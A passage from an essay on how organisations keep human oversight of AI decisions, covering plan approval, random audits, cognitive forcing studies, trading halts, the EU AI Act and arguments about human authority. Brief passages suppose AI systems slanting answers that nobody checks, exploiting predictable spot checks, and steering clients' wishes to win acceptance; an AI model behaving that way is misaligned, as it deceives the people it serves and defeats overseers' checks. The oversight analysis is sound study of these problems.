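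She keeps control over the aim, the method and what the agent must never do, and she uses it before anyone is harmed. Claude Code users evidently exercised this kind of control, since they rejected 39% of plans. But one approval now covers 400 people, so if she overlooks the deadline, the mistake can affect all of them.

If a postal strike begins a week later, the agent can follow the plan exactly and still refuse people who never received its letter. By approving the plan instead of each refusal, the caseworker gave up many chances to wonder why nobody was replying.

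The office can recover some of them by making the approval conditional. For example, the agent might have to stop and ask again if fewer than half of applicants reply. This rule would detect the strike even if nobody had thought of strikes, because many different problems lower the reply rate. It would not detect a change that doesn't affect the reply rate, such as a court ruling that alters who qualifies.

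The agent's freedom to act also depends on what she approves. If she approves only a goal, such as deciding all 400 applications within a month, the agent can change its method when the post stops, but it may choose a method she would have rejected. A limit, such as never refusing anyone without confirming that a letter arrived, still protects applicants when the plan fails. Software can enforce many limits on every action without using any of her time.

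Approving a plan does not ensure that the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A person or program therefore has to compare the finished work with the plan, which can be hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents on tasks with hidden defects. They resolved the defect in 10 of 36 such tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

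Participants who rated themselves better at Python programming oversaw the agents more effectively, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The sample was small, but the result suggests that an office should have people who know casework well approve plans, even if they have little practice supervising agents.

### Checking cases at random

Escalation and plan approval both leave a large stream of decisions that nobody has examined. An office can learn how good those decisions are by checking a random sample. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one mistake is

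$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

If a reviewer who recognises every mistake finds none in 300 sampled decisions, the office can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The number of checks hardly depends on whether the system makes 10,000 decisions or 10 million, so the share of decisions that need checking falls as the volume grows. To be as confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, the office needs about 3,000 checks with no mistakes.

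Reviewers who miss mistakes make the result look better than it is. If they recognise only 60% of mistakes and the error rate is 1%, 300 checks have about an 84% chance of finding at least one. The office needs about 500 checks to get back to 95%. It can estimate how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting known errors among the items they check.

A sample that contains only a few mistakes gives a rough estimate of the total. If 3 of 300 checked decisions are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. At 10,000 decisions a day, that means between 20 and 290 mistakes a day.

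Sampling can't protect a particular applicant. If caseworkers check 300 of 10,000 letters, each wrong letter has a 3% chance of being checked. If 100 letters are wrong, the caseworkers will stop about three before they go out, and the other 97 will reach their applicants. At 8 minutes a check, the office spends 2,400 minutes, or a working day for six caseworkers, to learn that it has a problem. It then has to find and fix the cause. Sampling therefore works well where mistakes are similar and reversible, but it is a poor safeguard if a single mistake would be a disaster.

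A simple random sample can also miss a problem that affects few people. Suppose the system wrongly refuses all 50 applicants that day who have a legal guardian. There is about a one-in-five chance that none of them is among the 300. The office can check some groups more heavily, provided it records each case's chance of selection and corrects for it. Suppose it checks one refusal in ten and one approval in eighty:

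| | Decisions | Checked | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 2,000 | 200 | 6 | 60 |
| Approvals | 8,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 |

Each mistake among the checked refusals represents ten, and each one among the checked approvals represents eighty, for a total of about 140. If the office scaled up the 7 mistakes in 300 checks without this weighting, it would estimate 233. Khosravi and Huo use the same weighting to compare a team with the person or the AI alone when the office can redo only some cases. They show that the average stays unbiased even if the office predicts badly which cases are worth redoing, as long as every case has some chance of selection. If a manager picks the files by hand, some have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that.

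Random checks are particularly useful alongside escalation because they can find mistakes the system made with high confidence. In the earlier example, 300 mistakes remained among the 9,500 drafts that the system did not escalate. If the office used 100 of its 500 daily reviews on a random sample of those drafts, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. In exchange, it would skip the 100 escalated drafts that would benefit least from review.

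### Helping the reviewer judge

An office can use AI to help a person judge each case, instead of reducing the number of cases she sees. An AI summary gives her less to read, while an AI critic looks for flaws in a piece of work and points out places that may need her attention.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant of this kind on debt cases. When a debtor never responds to a lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but someone still has to check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. With the assistant, participants made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed at the time the lender wrote off the debt, 47% fewer about the last payment date and the time limit for suing, and 48% fewer about the debtor's address.

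Most of the improvement came from participants rejecting fewer valid filings. The evidence that they caught more defective ones is weak because the cases contained few defects, and for some requirements the change was only one or two cases. Catching defects matters more to debtors, since a missed defect can mean that someone loses a case the court should have thrown out.

The reviewers could have become more accurate by copying a good assistant, so higher accuracy does not show that they formed their own view. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined this more directly with 122 questions that its escalation method sent to people because the AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. Among participants who saw its suggestions, 77% adopted the suggestion when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The suggestions improved their accuracy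 on questions the AI had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on the others.

So people often followed the AI on the same questions that the method had sent them because the AI was unsure. Advice may also make people less likely to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who could consult an AI were less willing to decline to answer than people without one, even when the AI's advice was wrong. A caseworker who no longer says "I don't know" also stops asking colleagues for help or phoning the applicant.

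If an official reviewing an application recorded her own decision before seeing the AI's comments, the office could see how often the comments changed her mind, but the AI would save her little time. The AI could instead point out evidence without recommending a decision. If it flags that the hospital letter on page 14 has a different date from the application, she can check this in half a minute and decide what it means. She still depends on the AI to some extent, because she may read the pages it doesn't flag less carefully.

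### AI as the engine, people as the steering wheel

In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a design that needs even less human attention. People judge a small number of questions with care, and competing AI systems answer the rest. The organisers reward or combine the AI systems according to how well they match the human judgements, so that people still set the direction.

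A project called Deep Funding has tried this to divide money among the software projects that Ethereum relies on. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) describes about 30 direct dependencies, which rely on about 5,000 others, too many for any panel to assess. Each AI system proposes a share for every project, while jurors see two projects at a time and say which is more valuable and by how much. The organisers use these comparisons to decide which proposals are most accurate and how to combine them.

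In the first trial, 51 jurors made 611 comparisons. Two jurors judging the same pair agreed 89% of the time when the projects came from the varied second group, but only 63% of the time when they were direct dependencies. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. Jurors who thought for longer did not seem to make better decisions, though thinking time was inferred from the gaps between votes and agreement was the only measure of quality.

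Jurors also found it hard to say how much more valuable one project was than another. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the funding project's later voting tool, the jurors' median answer was 5 times, but the shares that best fitted all their answers implied a median of 1.8 times. With so few human judgements, one careless answer can redirect a large sum. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as another tool, which helped give Solidity about a quarter of all the funding.

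The new tool, Verdict, gave jurors AI-written summaries, which they liked, and an AI's recommendation for each comparison. For the indirect dependencies, it filled in suggested shares and asked each project's maintainers to correct them. This saved a lot of work, since maintainers typically changed perhaps 4 to 7 entries. But an AI system that proposes similar shares will now match the "human" answers well, whether or not the shares are right.

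At least one competitor took advantage of this. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Anas reports treating the tool's suggested shares as the strongest evidence of what the jury would say, assuming that most jurors would edit only a few. That was a sensible way to compete, but it also meant that one AI's output helped set the target for another, with people making small corrections in between.

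Getting more human judgement proved difficult. About 20 jurors completed the process in the first three months with Verdict, and its developer concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, not the software. The best data came from sessions in which an organiser met with or called a maintainer, an approach that doesn't scale.

The design also depends on spot checks, because an AI developer has little reason to be honest about answers that nobody will examine. Suppose a developer gains $1 from each slanted answer that goes undetected. If a jury checks 1% of answers at random and recognises every slanted one, the penalty has to be more than $99 to make slanting unprofitable. If the jury recognises only half of them, the penalty has to be more than $199. The checks also have to be unpredictable, since a developer that knows which answers the jury will examine can slant the rest.

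CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that Buterin wants anyone to be able to trigger a spot check, with a human jury giving the verdict. People who suspect a problem can then act on it, but random checks are still needed for problems that nobody suspects. AMBCrypto quotes Buterin as accepting that the arrangement has to start from "some ground truth signal that you trust". He also expects jurors to use language models themselves. *Deep Funding*, a set of critical notes on the project, objects that nobody tests the quality of the final shares after the organisers set them.

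A benefit office could use the same design to choose among several AI systems. Its ten caseworkers could spend one day deciding 100 randomly chosen applications, at 40 minutes each, without seeing any AI's answers. The office could then adopt the system that agreed with them most often and let it decide all other applications without a caseworker reading the files. A hundred cases would be enough to reject a bad system but not to separate two good ones, since the difference between matching 95 decisions and matching 92 may be luck. The caseworkers would have to repeat the exercise when the rules or the applicants changed.

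## Designs and rules that slow the system or keep people in practice

A caseworker who gets the right files may still adopt the AI's answer before thinking about them if that answer is already on her screen. Her office can change what she sees when she decides and how often she works without the system. Slowing the system itself is harder for one office to do alone, and some measures work only if a law or a market's rules impose them on everyone.

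### Friction at the moment of decision

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes someone think before accepting an answer. Doctors use some, such as checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

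In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
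| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people with no AI did better still. Over all questions, forcing made no significant difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people with forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its answer at once. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing made people rely less on the AI's correct answers.

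Forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on those it got right. At those rates, forcing would reduce total accuracy once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time. The rates are rough because they come from rounded averages. The simulated AI alone would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, well above any of the groups.

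Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Their evidence is a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. People found the forcing designs more complex than the designs that gave immediate answers, but average ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system did not differ significantly between the two. A manager who picks software by staff survey could still choose the version with which staff catch fewer mistakes.

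In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Before judging the work, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some had no prompt.

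Ghosh and colleagues write in their summary that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. It was clearly better than the what-if prompt, but not clearly better than no prompt. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of judging the work accurately were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt, which would lower an accuracy of 60% to about 40%. The raw figures show the opposite, and the paper does not resolve the contradiction, so the experiment is poor evidence that either prompt is better than none.

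Other results are also mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that showing only part of an explanation reduced overreliance in tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, where three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. It also describes five studies where explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Making the file easy to check might therefore help an office more than making the caseworker pause.

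Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make that advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all when given afterwards.

Friction also takes up working time. A 30-second delay on each of 50 drafts adds 25 minutes to a caseworker's day, about the time she needs for three full reviews. If her daily target stays the same, she has to take those minutes from her reading. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured reliance on AI advice at 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest saving prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" for high-stakes moments, which would take less time and might stop people from answering them by habit.

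### Practice without the system

A system that slows a caseworker down can make her use her judgement, but it cannot restore judgement she has lost. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox argues that employers should require regular work without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

The rules for pilots are narrower than this comparison suggests. American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and must train to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, such as slow flight. They can do both in a simulator. Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged but not required airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions allow.

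Researchers know more about which flying skills fade than about whether practice preserves them. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A caseworker's judgement is more like these tasks than like handling the controls, so caseworkers should practise weighing evidence rather than typing letters.

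Casner's study did not assign some pilots to practise and others not to. Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots with more recent manual flying handled a simulated aircraft better on some measures, but those pilots may have differed in other ways. There is even less evidence about people who review AI. A randomised trial that gave some teams extra practice would settle the matter, but it has only been proposed.

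Rotation, which moves people between tasks, mainly protects attention. Under European Union rules, airport screeners facing an uninterrupted flow of X-ray images should normally review them for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which could also protect skill. They point out that breaks and rotation don't depend on the reviewer noticing that her judgement has slipped.

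Suppose each of the office's ten caseworkers works without the system one working day in twenty. On that day, a caseworker decides 10 cases instead of reviewing 50 drafts. Every twenty working days, the office therefore gives up 500 of its 10,000 reviews and gets 100 unaided decisions. If the office chooses those cases at random, it can also use them to measure the system's accuracy, which it would otherwise have to pay for separately.

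Applicants could also be harmed. If caseworkers alone get 85% of cases right and the system gets 90%, those 100 people would receive about five more wrong decisions than they would from the system. The office can reduce this risk by comparing the caseworker's answer with the system's before sending the decision letter. It can also use closed cases for practice, though caseworkers may try less hard when nobody's income depends on the result.

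### Trading halts and batch auctions

Another way to give people time is to pause automated systems. American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, though neither halt applies shortly before the close. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading four times in March 2020.

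A trading halt can also encourage the selling it is supposed to interrupt. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. This gave investors a reason to sell before the market shut, and prices reached both limits on two of the first four trading days. The regulator then suspended the scheme.

Trading halts are for emergencies, but Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, wanted to remove the reward for being fastest in ordinary trading. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When the price of S&P 500 futures jumps in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same shares is briefly mispriced, and the first trader to act on the difference makes the profit. The three economists found that such opportunities typically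 lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. Traders had spent heavily on speed, but the profit from each opportunity hardly changed.

They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. If one trader is faster than another by δ and each interval lasts τ, the advantage matters only when news arrives in the last δ of the interval. The share of news for which it matters is

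$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

This is one in a thousand if the lead is a ten-thousandth of a second and the interval is a tenth of a second. Even then, several fast traders would have to compete on price, because arriving first within the interval would not help.

Few exchanges have replaced continuous trading with such auctions. Taiwan's exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020. Exchanges sell fast connections, so many would lose income if speed stopped mattering.

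A speed limit is most stable if all the business passes through one venue, everyone there follows the same rules, and breaches are easy to detect. An exchange can enforce a fixed interval between auctions because its own computers match the orders and record when they arrive. American shares trade on many exchanges, so market-wide halts depend on regulators requiring all of them to stop together.

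No authority sets a common pace for most AI work, such as translations or contracts. A client who doesn't want to wait for human review can go to another supplier or run an openly available model, and someone who receives a finished document cannot tell how long anyone spent reading it.

A benefit office is better placed to slow its system down, because applicants have nowhere else to go, a single authority makes the rules, and the software records when each letter leaves. The office could hold each day's letters overnight while caseworkers check a random sample. If they find too many mistakes, the office could stop the whole batch, which would also protect people whose files nobody checked.

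Suppose the delay costs each of 10,000 applicants 50 cents, or $5,000 a day, and a faulty update would produce 1,000 extra wrong letters that each do $350 of harm, or $350,000 in total. Ignoring the cost of the checks, holding the letters is worthwhile if it stops such a batch more than once every 70 working days. If such faults are rarer, the office might hold only the refusals.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

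Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

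The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Systems that decide eligibility for essential public benefits are on the high-risk list. Under the 2026 amendment, the duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws begin on 2 August 2028.

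Article 14 sets no minimum for the time a reviewer has for each case or the share of mistakes she must catch. It requires that she be able to stay aware of automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions did not prevent that bias. The World Economic Forum article therefore proposes that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system. An office could demonstrate this by deliberately inserting errors for reviewers to catch.

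### Decisions reserved for people

Some rules reserve a decision for people regardless of how well a machine performs. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections or penalties. It also sets no limit on how much AI may contribute to the warnings and options that a president sees. A leader with ten minutes to act on a machine's report of incoming missiles would still decide whether to launch, but would have little means of checking the report.

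Germany's general administrative law allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. The country's law on social benefits allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. If software decides whether there is such a reason, an unusual applicant may never reach an official.

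Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from letting AI alone deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must decide. But requiring a professional to decide does not ensure that they read the file, and Cigna's doctors were already signing the rejections that ProPublica described.

### Green's criticism and the moral crumple zone

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who has the final say.

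That person may then take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, but a human operator can end up protecting the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator showed operators that the controls had signalled a valve to close, but not that the valve had stuck open. Accounts that blamed operator error gave too little weight to how the control room made that error likely.

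A caseworker who has 24 seconds per letter is in a similar position. If a family loses its income, the refusal has her name on it, even though her manager set the pace and a supplier wrote the software.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review the justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency adopted the system. He does not conclude that agencies should simply remove the reviewer and keep using the algorithm.

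Oversight sometimes works. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, caught many of the effects of a faulty score. This is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

Defenders of oversight duties can also argue that a weak duty gives a court something to enforce. Without the rule against purely automated decisions, the court in the SCHUFA case could not have asked how heavily lenders relied on the score. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want to keep oversight, and want developers and employers to give overseers the conditions they need.

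Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility would excuse a caseworker who had no time to learn about the case, but only if investigators apply them. Her employer can still dismiss her long before a court considers how much time she had.

Green's alternative also has drawbacks. Public review takes months, and a committee can approve a plausible report as carelessly as a caseworker approves a plausible letter. An agency may also need to test the system on old or duplicate cases first to show how its reviewers will perform. The extra time and work seem justified for a system that will decide thousands of people's incomes, but not for software that sorts the office's mail.

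### Who pays, and who can act alone

| Measure | Who loses time or money | Can one organisation adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Friction before accepting an answer | Reviewers lose minutes, and some correct AI answers go unused | Yes, if it lowers its targets to match |
| Practice and rotation | The employer pays for slower work or more staff | Yes, though a rival can hire the people it trained |
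| Halts and overnight holds | Customers or applicants wait | Only if they cannot easily go elsewhere |
| Batch auctions | The fastest traders, and exchanges that sell speed | An exchange can, but may lose business to others |
| Legal oversight duties | Developers and users of the system pay, and reviewers may take the blame | It can adopt the same practices, but only a law binds its rivals |
| Reserved decisions | People wait, and may get worse decisions if the machine is better | Yes for its own decisions, but a state may want its rivals to do the same |

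At the benefit office, working unaided one day in twenty and waiting 30 seconds for every draft would together take about 11% of each caseworker's time. A public office can ask for a larger budget to cover the cost. A private firm under competitive pressure has to recover it by charging customers more or paying for fewer mistakes. If other people bear the harm from its mistakes, the firm saves money by leaving out both measures, unless the law makes it pay for that harm or requires its competitors to adopt the measures too.

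## Why people might keep the final say without being more competent

Employers usually defend the cost of human review by pointing to the mistakes that people catch. That defence works only for as long as people catch enough of them. If caseworkers may decide benefit claims because they decide better than a machine, they lose their claim to decide once a machine does better. The argument has four steps:

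1. Whoever decides best should decide.
2. Caseworkers have decided best until now.
3. An AI system now decides better.
4. Therefore, the AI system should decide.

Anyone who wants people to keep the final say can dispute step 3, which is still reasonable for many kinds of work but gets harder with each new system. Or they can reject step 1, but then they need a reason for human authority that doesn't depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Philosophers and lawyers have offered reasons based on people's preferences and on legitimacy. Both are somewhat persuasive, but they mostly protect people other than the caseworker.

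### The client and the architect

A client having a house built knows much less about buildings than her architect. He should overrule her about whether a beam can carry the roof, because the beam's strength doesn't depend on what she wants. But she decides whether the kitchen opens onto the living room. The house is for her, so a plan she dislikes has partly failed, however much other architects admire it. Her choice is evidence of what will suit her, and it also helps determine which plan is right. This would still be true if the designer were an AI system more skilled than any architect.

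One objection is that AI may predict people's wishes better than they can state them. Suppose a client asks for an open kitchen, and a system that has learned from thousands of homeowners correctly predicts that she will be tired of the noise within a year. If success means her satisfaction in five years, the system's prediction is a better guide than her request. The system should tell her, but if she still wants the open kitchen, overruling her would mean deciding for her that her later comfort matters more than what she wants now. She may also have had no settled wish to predict, since people often discover what they want by rejecting plans.

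Relying on a prediction of what someone would choose is easier to justify when the choices are small and numerous. A client who doesn't want to pick 60 door handles can leave them to the architect or to a system, and take back any choice she cares about. The architect or system then has the right to choose because she gave permission. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from expertise.

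An AI adviser can also shape its client's wishes, and if it supplies all the options, it can steer her choice without overruling her. If a developer rewards the system whenever clients accept its plans, the system can do well either by learning what they want or by getting them to want what it offers, and no one can tell which from the acceptance rate. This influence makes the client's stated wish less trustworthy, but it also undermines the system's prediction of that wish, because the system helped to create it. The client therefore has good reason to look at plans from someone else, but no reason to hand the decision to the adviser.

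Because their own preferences matter, benefit applicants have the final say on matters such as which training course to take, and a novelist has a say in how a translation of his book should sound. A caseworker's preferences give her little authority, because a benefit decision isn't meant to satisfy her wishes. Preference can justify authority for caseworkers and translators only when the people they serve want to deal with a human.

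### Knowing better and being in charge

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands. People often infer that those who know best should have this power. Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he asks what these experts can say to people who doubt their expertise. If one religion were true, its believers would know something important that atheists don't, but that wouldn't by itself entitle them to force atheists to live by its doctrines. Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Qualified views exclude vicious ones, such as the belief that one race should rule others,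 but include many that are merely mistaken. In politics, people with qualified views can usually dispute who the experts are. *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) applies this argument to the idea of giving economists extra votes.

Estlund also argues that democracy matters partly because of the quality of its decisions, not only because it is fair. A coin toss between two candidates would be just as fair as an election and far cheaper, but hardly anyone would accept the winner's authority. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer has a duty to hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict. Democratic laws can likewise bind people because the process does better than chance, and does best among the processes that all qualified points of view can accept. Even if a more accurate process exists, its accuracy alone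 doesn't give it authority.

*Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff, 2014) defends a different reason to obey: someone who disobeys a law that everyone had an equal say in making fails to respect the others as equals. More accurate AI would not weaken this duty, which depends on how citizens should treat one another.

Estlund's critics think he gives expertise too little weight. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a far better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that testing authority by what people can accept comes close to assuming that democracy is right. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's reasoning does not rule out every form of rule by those who know best, but agrees that greater expertise doesn't necessarily justify greater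 authority.

AI could weaken Estlund's argument in some areas, because an office can run a system on thousands of old files and publish how often it was right. When people agree on what counts as a correct answer, such as whether an applicant's income is below the limit, it becomes unreasonable to keep disputing a well-tested system's expertise. But when they disagree, such as over whether caring for a sick parent excuses a missed appointment, the test measures only how often the system agrees with whoever marked its answers. Estlund's argument therefore supports human authority over contested values better than over facts.

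Equal say gives citizens control over the rules, and over whether the office uses an AI system at all. But it leaves open who applies the rules to each file, so it also doesn't give the caseworker the final say. Nobody elected her, and the office hired her partly for her expertise. Her power comes from a legislature, which could give the same power to a machine.

### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

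A legislature may lose legitimacy by delegating decisions to machines, even if it does so freely. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate process must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

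Danaher gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. A toaster can end up beside a novel, and a worker has to rely on the software to find either. Everyone knows the purpose is to save space, but nobody can keep track of the arrangement. Danaher worries that public decision-making will go the same way, starting with systems that people can follow and gradually adding others that they can't.

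He thinks that if the state is to treat citizens as equals, they must know more than a system's purpose. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind its decisions, though not every technical detail. Trade secrets and government secrecy make this harder. Systems that learn their own rules from data are often hard even for programmers to interpret, and each new program depends on many older ones.

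Danaher does not recommend dismantling these systems, because they can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss and may treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that governments can keep those benefits while preserving meaningful participation. He considers keeping a person in the process, among other solutions, but thinks it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

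AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a planned Nevada system meant to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence, cutting the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and sign it if she agreed. At an average reading speed, she could read about 1,200 words in five minutes, enough for a short ruling but not for the transcript as well. If she disagreed, she would have to revise the document, and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. The referee would officially decide every case, but she would have little time to take part in the decision and a good reason to agree with the system.

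Human decisions are also hard to follow, because the reasons in a caseworker's letter may not be the ones that persuaded her, and the applicant cannot check. A language model's stated reasons may be just as poor a guide to how it reached its answer. The office could partly meet Danaher's demand by making each refusal depend on its stated reasons. If an applicant shows that those reasons are wrong, the refusal would lapse, however the caseworker or system reached it.

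### The case for following whoever decides better

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known argument that authority can come from being right more often. His "service conception", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a captain who wants to enter an unfamiliar harbour safely has good reason to obey a pilot who knows the channel. Raz thought that such directions should replace the person's own assessment, not just be weighed alongside it, since a captain who obeys only when he agrees gets no benefit from having a pilot.

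A caseworker who wants to pay the right people is in a similar position. When she disagrees with a more accurate system about a yes-or-no decision, the system is usually right. If she can't tell when it is wrong, she does best by always following it. On Raz's test, this is a strong reason to treat its answers as binding, and the test doesn't require an authority to be human.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter reports the philosopher Stephen Darwall's objection that Raz does not distinguish clearly enough between expertise and authority. For instance, it may be foolish to ignore a good pension adviser, but she has no right to order her clients to save more. Peter gives a more practical reason for doubting that political authority can rest on expertise: political questions are often so complex that nobody has reliable enough expertise. Better AI could weaken that reason but would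 not answer Darwall's objection.

Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Choosing a spouse is an obvious example. Even if a system arranged happier marriages than people do, someone who married on its orders would have given up something important. The exception could also cover a country's choice of its laws, if citizens governing themselves counts as deciding for oneself.

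The exception does not apply to the caseworker, because she is deciding for somebody else. A family that loses its income by mistake does not benefit from her having used her own judgement.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose guidelines call for people to review important automated decisions and have final authority over them. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also held that an algorithm's risk score must not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

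Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about each person, and harm to society. He concludes that none supports a general right. His conclusion applies to the benefit office because he thinks machines are best suited to decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have long records, including welfare claims.

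Huq also finds human and machine decisions harder to separate than they seem, because people always choose a system's aim and the data it learns from. He therefore thinks that demands for a human decision are really about when people are involved. An applicant at the benefit office who asks for a person wants someone to look at her file after the system has produced its answer.

Huq retells a story about the kind of mistake that leads people to demand human decisions. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance, and the error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq would deal with most such problems by giving people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports him and suggests that the public may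 eventually demand decisions by AI.

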